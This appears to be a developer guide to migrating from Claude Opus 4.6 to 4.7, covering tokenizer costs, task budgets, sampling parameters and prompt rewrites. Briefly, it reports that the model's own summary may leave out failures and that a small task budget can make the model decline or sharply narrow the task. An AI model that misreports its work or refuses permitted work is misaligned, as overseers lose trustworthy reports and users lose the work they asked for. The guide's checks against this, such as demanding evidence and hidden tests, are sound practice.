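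A severity limit also requires the model to rate how serious a bug is, often without the facts it needs. A one-cent error in a total looks trivial unless the reviewer knows that the accountant's software rejects the whole file when totals disagree.

It is better to find bugs first and filter them afterwards. The team can prompt the model to list every suspected bug, with estimates of its severity and of the model's certainty. They can then sort the list and drop the minor items themselves, or use a second request to have the model do it. If the first request must be selective, it should specify which consequences make a bug worth reporting, for example "report anything that could change an amount, a date or a customer's data".

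### What the user should supply

Anthropic advises users to treat Opus 4.7 like a capable engineer to whom they are delegating work. The first message should contain the purpose of the task, its constraints, the relevant files and the acceptance criteria, which are the conditions that the finished work has to meet. For the invoice program, a request might look like this:

```
Contracts that start on 29 February must renew on 28 February
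in years that are not leap years. The code is in renewals.py.

The work is finished when:
- "make test-dates" passes, with no changes to the existing tests
- the 2025 export is the same as before, except for these contracts
- the sample invoice, saved as an image, shows the full total and due date

Run all three checks after your last edit. For each one, give me
the command and its result. List anything you could not check.
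```

In this request, the user sets both the standard and the check, which "Make sure it works" would leave to the model. The request also includes the rule about 28 February, which no test invented by the model could reveal.

The tests have to run in the agent's environment. If they need a password, a database or a package that the agent doesn't have, the agent can only read the code and guess. Before starting a long run, users should try the test command themselves and confirm that at least one test fails because of the bug, since a test that already passes can't show that the bug is gone.

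To check visual output, the model needs a way to see it, such as a browser tool that takes screenshots or a command that turns a PDF into an image. Without one, it can confirm, for example, that a program created an invoice, but not that the invoice is readable.

In the last lines of the request, the user asks for evidence because the model's own summary may leave out failures. The user can easily compare a command and its output with the session's record, and can rerun the tests in a few seconds. For important work, it is worth keeping a few tests hidden from the agent and running them at the end.

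## Token counts, budgets and the move from Opus 4.6

Tests, notes and screenshots add tokens to a run, and most text also takes more tokens in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6. The price per token is the same for both models, so the same work can cost more. Anthropic warned customers about this at launch and recommended measuring the difference on their own traffic.

Three changes can raise the bill:

- The new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, turns the same text into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, according to Anthropic.
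- The model thinks more at higher effort levels, mainly on later turns of agentic runs.
- Images above the old size limits use up to about three times as many tokens.

Anthropic nevertheless reports that token use improved at every effort level in its internal coding evaluation. This could happen if Opus 4.7 does the same work with less text. If the same text now counts as 1.33 times as many tokens, the model has to write 25% less to produce the same number of output tokens.

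### The new tokenizer

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. One tokenizer might have "renewals" on its list, while another splits it into "renew" and "als", so the same word counts as two billable tokens instead of one.

Anthropic says the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text and contributes to better results on many tasks. Anthropic gives no score that isolates this effect, so customers can measure how the tokenizer changes their costs but not how much it improves their results.

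Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran the same files through Anthropic's token-counting service for both models. Two months later, in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, he tested more documents using Sonnet 4.6, which has the same tokenizer as Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports more counts by the developer Abhishek Ray.

| Text | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer | Ratio | Measured by |
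|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,366 | 1.01 | Willison |
| 30-page PDF, mostly text | 56,482 | 60,934 | 1.08 | Willison |
| Python file of 4,279 lines | 44,014 | 56,118 | 1.28 | Willison |
| Claude Code content, average | | | 1.325 | Ray |
| Universal Declaration, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 1.33 | Willison |
| Universal Declaration, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 1.42 | Willison |
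| A `CLAUDE.md` file | | | 1.445 | Ray |
| Opus 4.7's system prompt | 5,039 | 7,335 | 1.46 | Willison |
| Technical documentation | | | 1.47 | Ray |

Four of these nine results, including ordinary English prose, are above Anthropic's range. Anthropic's current migration guide still gives an upper limit of about 35%, which is too low for many English prompts.

The PDF's token count probably grew so little because the servers turn its pages into images, which the tokenizer doesn't affect. Ray found that token counts rose more for code than for prose, but Willison's Python file had a smaller increase than his English document. These tests covered too few files to establish a reliable rule, so developers should count the tokens in their own prompts.

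The new counts also affect limits that developers set in tokens. A context window of 1 million tokens holds about as much English on Opus 4.7 as 700,000 tokens did on Opus 4.6. Programs that summarise a conversation at a set token count will do so earlier, and cost calculators that assume a fixed number of characters per token will underestimate costs.

### What customers paid

In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, the largest study of real bills, Summerville compared over one million text-only requests from OpenRouter customers who had mostly used Opus 4.6 and then switched to Opus 4.7. OpenRouter records Anthropic's token count for each request and also its own, which treats every four ordinary characters as one token. OpenRouter's count doesn't depend on the model, so a change in the ratio between the two counts shows the effect of the new tokenizer.

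| Prompt size (OpenRouter's count) | Extra tokens for the same text | Change in median response length | Change in cost per OpenRouter token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 42% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 34% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 32% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | 32% | +19% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | +26% | +15.3% |

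Summerville attributes the smaller rise in cost mainly to caching, because most of the extra tokens in long prompts came from the cache at a 90% discount. But the discount alone can't explain it, because if 80% of a prompt comes from the cache on both models and its token count rises by 32%, its cost also rises by 32%. The increase can be smaller only if a larger share of the prompt came from the cache on Opus 4.7, or if customers changed how they used the model.

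Opus 4.7's responses were much shorter than Opus 4.6's for short prompts and longer for long ones. This helps to explain why Anthropic called Opus 4.7 less verbose in one place and quite verbose in another. Anthropic says the model adjusts response length to how complex it judges the task to be.

Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* covers 17,000 Claude Code users who switched to Opus 4.7. After adjusting for the type and amount of work, Jellyfish found that costs rose by 17% on average. Jellyfish attributes the increase to the tokenizer, but Claude Code's default effort also rose to xhigh with the new model, so the figure combines the effects of several changes.

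Jellyfish also found a smaller increase among users whose sessions contained more thinking, and suggests this is because input tokens make up a smaller share of the total in those sessions. That explanation is doubtful, since Summerville saw the same inflation in output tokens. More likely, Opus 4.7 wrote less when it did much of the work by thinking, but neither study tested this.

Some higher estimates are based on sample texts rather than bills. Willison expected Opus 4.7 to cost around 40% more, based on one system prompt. A community website collected 483 comparisons, with an average increase of 37.4% in both tokens and cost. But people chose which texts to submit, and the calculation doesn't account for changes in how much the model writes.

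Jellyfish accuses Anthropic of having "quietly raised Opus prices". The complaint about price is largely fair, because most customers now pay more to process the same text. But Anthropic didn't do this quietly, since it disclosed the change in its launch announcement. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.7 may need fewer tokens to finish a task, which a comparison of single requests can't show. Jellyfish came closer to testing this by adjusting for the amount of work, and it still found an increase.

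### One agentic run on both models

In this invented example, an agent fixes the layout of an invoice page and checks every change in a browser. All the token counts for Opus 4.6 are assumptions, except the size of the screenshots.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 20 |
| Opening prompt, with instructions, tools and files | 20,000 tokens | 26,000 tokens |
| Visible text and tool call in each response | 400 | 520 |
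| Thinking in each response | 400 | 520, rising to 780 in the last ten |
| Text in each tool result | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Full-HD screenshot in each tool result | 1,560 | 2,691 |

The example makes four further assumptions:

- The new tokenizer produces 30% more tokens for all text.
- Opus 4.7 thinks 50% more in the second half of the run. Anthropic gives no figure for this, so 50% is a guess.
- The first 19 responses each lead to one tool result, and the program keeps all thinking and screenshots in the conversation.
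- Each request arrives before the cache expires. The program therefore pays $6.25 per million tokens to process and store new input, and $0.50 to reread old input.

| | Opus 4.6 tokens | Cost | Opus 4.7 tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input reread from the cache | 954,560 | $0.48 | 1,363,661 | $0.68 |
| New input stored in the cache | 83,840 | $0.52 | 123,929 | $0.77 |
| Output, including thinking | 16,000 | $0.40 | 23,400 | $0.59 |
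| **Total** | | **$1.40** | | **$2.04** |

The run costs 46% more on Opus 4.7. Adding the changes one at a time gives the share of each:

| Change | Added cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | | $1.40 |
| New tokenizer | 32.5 cents | $1.73 |
| More thinking in the last ten responses | 8.4 cents | $1.81 |
| Larger screenshots | 23.1 cents | $2.04 |

The tokenizer causes about half of the increase. Screenshots cause over a third, which the developer can avoid by shrinking the images to the size Opus 4.6 received. Without caching, the run would cost $5.59 on Opus 4.6 and $8.02 on Opus 4.7, so caching saves far more than moving to Opus 4.7 adds.

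The weakest assumption is that both models need 20 requests. If Opus 4.7 made fewer mistakes and finished in 14, the run would cost about $1.36, slightly less than on Opus 4.6. At 15 requests, it would cost more. A saving like Anthropic's is possible on this kind of work, but only if Opus 4.7 needs almost a third fewer requests.

### Effort, task budgets and max_tokens

Developers have three settings that affect how many tokens a run uses:

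| | Effort | Task budget | `max_tokens` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sets | How thorough the model is | A token target for all the work after one user message | The most tokens one response can contain |
| Does the model know about it? | Yes, it receives the level | Yes, it receives a countdown | No |
| Does the API enforce it? | No | No | Yes |
| If it is too small | Shallow reasoning and skipped checks | Partial work, or a refusal to start | A response that stops partway through |

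Opus 4.7 introduced task budgets. To set one, the developer adds a `task_budget` with a total number of tokens to `output_config` and sends a header that turns on the beta feature. The minimum has been 20,000 tokens since launch, and a smaller number causes a 400 error.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the server inserts a marker into the conversation that shows how many tokens remain. The model uses this count to decide what to do first and when to finish, and it thinks less as the budget runs down.

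The budget counts thinking, tool calls, tool results and visible text, but each only once. In Anthropic's example, a developer asks for a security check of some code and sets a budget of 100,000:

1. The model writes 5,000 tokens of thinking and a tool call, which leaves 95,000.
2. The tool returns 2,800 tokens. The model writes another 4,000, which leaves 88,200.
3. A second tool returns 1,200 tokens, and the model writes a report of 6,000. The run ends with 81,000 left.

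A task budget limits the amount of work directly and the cost only indirectly. The program resends the whole conversation with each request, and Anthropic bills for all of it, but the repeated part doesn't count toward the budget. On Opus 4.7, the invoice run above would use about 99,000 tokens of a task budget, excluding the opening prompt, while Anthropic would bill almost 1.5 million input tokens, most of them at the cached rate.

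The same run would use up the minimum budget of 20,000 tokens after about four of its 20 steps. The model might fix one part of the page and report that the budget didn't allow for the rest. In June, Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that a budget that was clearly too small could also make the model decline the task or sharply reduce its scope. Developers who see unexpected refusals after setting a budget should raise it before looking for other causes.

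Anthropic recommends running a sample of tasks without a budget, then setting the initial budget at the 99th percentile of per-task token use. It advises against setting a budget for open-ended work where quality matters more than speed.

A few details can cause trouble:

- The API doesn't report how much of the budget is left, so the developer's program has to keep its own count.
- A program that summarises old messages should send the unspent amount in a field called `remaining`. If it also lowers that number on every request while resending the full history, the model gets a countdown that falls too fast and stops early.
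- Changing the budget partway through a run prevents reuse of the cached prompt.
- A new user message starts a new budget, but the countdown currently still includes earlier work that remains in the conversation.
- Claude Code and Cowork don't support task budgets.

The API doesn't show the model the `max_tokens` limit, so the model can't adjust its response to fit. When a response reaches the limit, the API cuts it off, even partway through thinking or a tool call, and returns the stop reason `max_tokens`. The developer still pays for the incomplete response.

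A token limit that was sufficient on Opus 4.6 can be too low on Opus 4.7. In the invoice run, Opus 4.6 writes 800 tokens per response, well under the limit of 1,200. On Opus 4.7, the first ten responses are 1,040 tokens each and still fit. The eleventh needs 1,300, so the API cuts it off at 1,200.

Anthropic recommends starting with a `max_tokens` of 64,000 at xhigh or max effort, because one response may contain long thinking and several tool calls or a whole new file. A higher limit costs nothing extra unless the model uses the additional tokens. Programs should stream these responses, because non-streaming requests with limits above about 16,000 can time out.

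None of the three settings caps the cost of a whole run. With a limit of 64,000 tokens per request, 20 requests could in theory produce 1.28 million output tokens, which would cost $32. A developer who needs a firm limit has to add up the usage after each response and stop the program when the total reaches the maximum.

### Converting a request

The following request works on Opus 4.6. It belongs to a program that shows users a summary of the model's reasoning.

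```python
with client.messages.stream(
    model="claude-opus-4-6",
    max_tokens=32000,
    top_p=0.95,
    thinking={"type": "enabled", "budget_tokens": 16000},
    tools=tools,
    messages=messages,
) as stream:
    response = stream.get_final_message()
```

For coding work on Opus 4.7, it becomes:

```python
with client.messages.stream(
    model="claude-opus-4-7",
    output_config={"effort": "xhigh"},
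    thinking={"display": "summarized", "type": "adaptive"},
    max_tokens=64000,
    tools=tools,
    messages=messages,
) as stream:
    response = stream.get_final_message()
```

| Line | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | New name, with no date added | The first request has to fill the cache again, because the models don't share one |
| `max_tokens` | Doubled to 64,000 | Xhigh effort needs room, and the same text uses more tokens |
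| `top_p` | Removed | Opus 4.7 returns an error for any non-default value |
| `thinking` | Adaptive, with no budget | Opus 4.7 rejects manual budgets |
| `display` | Added | Without it, users would see no reasoning |
| `output_config` | Added | The API would otherwise use high effort |
| `tools`, `messages` | Unchanged | The format is the same, but the wording may need work |

A thinking budget doesn't convert exactly to an effort level, because effort affects more than thinking. The effort level belongs in `output_config`, but it is easy to misplace. A developer's post on the Devtalk forum, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, shows it inside the `thinking` field.

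Replacing the old model name everywhere can cause other faults. Some programs turn on a feature only if the model's name contains "opus-4-6". If some traffic still goes to the older model, the developer should add the new name to that check and keep the old one. The *Model Migration Guide* also advises against adding a task budget during the move unless the developer has measured how large it should be.

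### Life without temperature, top_p and top_k

A program that uses `temperature` or `top_k` instead of `top_p` needs those lines removed too. All three parameters control how the model picks the next token from candidates with different probabilities.

Temperature controls how much the most likely candidates dominate. It raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. `top_k` keeps a fixed number of the most likely candidates, and `top_p` keeps just enough of the most likely ones for their probabilities to reach a given total, such as 95%.

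Developers often set the temperature to 0 to get the same answer every time, while others raised it for more varied writing or designs. In *How are you handling the Claude Opus 4.7 migration?*, another Devtalk user called the removal "a real migration task for anyone who tuned those values".

Anthropic replies that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, and it now recommends prompting to guide the model. The first point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a setting can reduce variation without eliminating it. Anthropic gives no technical reason for the removal.

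The suggested replacements vary in quality. The *Model Migration Guide* recommends low effort and a tighter prompt for consistent answers. Low effort makes the model do less work but doesn't necessarily make it less random, so it could reduce quality without making answers more consistent. Anthropic's structured outputs are a better option for data that must have a fixed format, because the developer specifies which fields the answer must contain.

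The advice on variety is more convincing. For a web page, the developer can ask the model for four visual directions, each with its own colours and typeface, and have the user pick one. This gives more control than a higher temperature, although it adds a step. For text, the developer can prompt the model to vary its phrasing and structure.

### Prompts that need rewriting

A request converted from Opus 4.6 can run without errors and still give worse results, because Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally. Anthropic says the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests the user didn't make. This is most noticeable at low effort.

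Suppose a developer wants the due dates on ten invoices written in the same format, but the prompt says "Write the due date on the first invoice as day, month, year." Opus 4.6 might apply the format to all ten. Opus 4.7 will probably change only the first, so the developer has to write "on every invoice".

Anthropic argues that this behaviour makes the model more precise and predictable, especially for extracting data and for programs with carefully written prompts. That helps when a program sends the same prompt thousands of times. It is less useful to someone typing a quick request, who now has to spell out what the older model would have inferred. Developers also have to spend time, once, finding instructions that worked only because Opus 4.6 interpreted them loosely.

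Opus 4.7 tends to call tools less often than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic says gives better results in most cases. But a support program that needs to look up a company's current prices could give outdated ones if the model answers from memory instead. Raising the effort to high or xhigh substantially increases tool use, and developers can also state in the prompt when a search is required.

This partly reverses Anthropic's earlier advice. For Opus 4.6, the *Model Migration Guide* recommends softening instructions such as "You MUST use this tool", because they would make that model call the tool too often. Its sample search instruction for Opus 4.7 again contains "you MUST call". Developers who softened their prompts for Opus 4.6 may have to make some of them firmer.

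Opus 4.6 delegated to subagents so readily that some developers told it to hold back. Opus 4.7 uses fewer subagents by default and reads instructions literally, so an old restriction may stop it from delegating at all. A better prompt explains when to use several subagents, such as for reading many separate files, and when to use none, such as for changing one function that the model can already see.

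Opus 4.7 gives regular progress updates during long runs, so an instruction like "summarise progress after every three tool calls" may produce too many and is worth removing. Its tone is also more direct than that of Opus 4.6, with fewer emoji and less reassurance, so a company that wants a warmer voice has to ask for it.

Anthropic's guide lists these differences, but the launch announcement mentions only the literal reading of prompts. The developer who listed the breaking changes on Devtalk complained of "more gotchas than the announcement implied", which seems fair. The safest way to switch is to send a sample of real requests to both models, fix the errors, and then change one prompt at a time.

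### Which rules still apply

Most of the interface changes are still in force on newer models, but some of the advice on prompts has changed.

| Rule on Opus 4.7 | Later models |
|---|---|
| New tokenizer | Later Opus models use it too. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 also produce about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 |
| No custom temperature, top_p or top_k | Still an error on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| No manual thinking budget | Still an error |
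| Task budgets, with a minimum of 20,000 tokens | Still in beta with the same minimum. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 support them, but Sonnet 5 doesn't |
| `max_tokens` of at least 64,000 at xhigh or max | Still Anthropic's advice |
| Literal reading of instructions | Continues on Opus 5 |
| Fewer subagents | Reversed on Opus 5, which delegates more readily than earlier models |

Willison's token counts for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by only five or six tokens per document, whatever its length, so the two models seem to divide text the same way and differ slightly in what the API adds to each request. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says that Sonnet 5.5 uses Sonnet 5's tokenizer. Anthropic also tells developers to leave out the three sampling parameters on Fable 5.2.

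Prompts written for Opus 4.7 need another review before a move to Opus 5. An instruction that encouraged delegation may lead Opus 5 to create too many subagents, so Anthropic suggests capping their number. It also recommends deleting general reminders to check the work, because Opus 5 already does this and the reminders make it check too much.

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 no longer let developers force a tool call, so programs that depend on tools need prompts that explain when a tool is necessary.

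Opus 5.5 is cheaper per token than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread cached input. With the same token counts as on Opus 4.7, the invoice run would cost about $1.36 on Opus 5.5, compared with $1.40 on Opus 4.6. The actual cost could be higher, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level.
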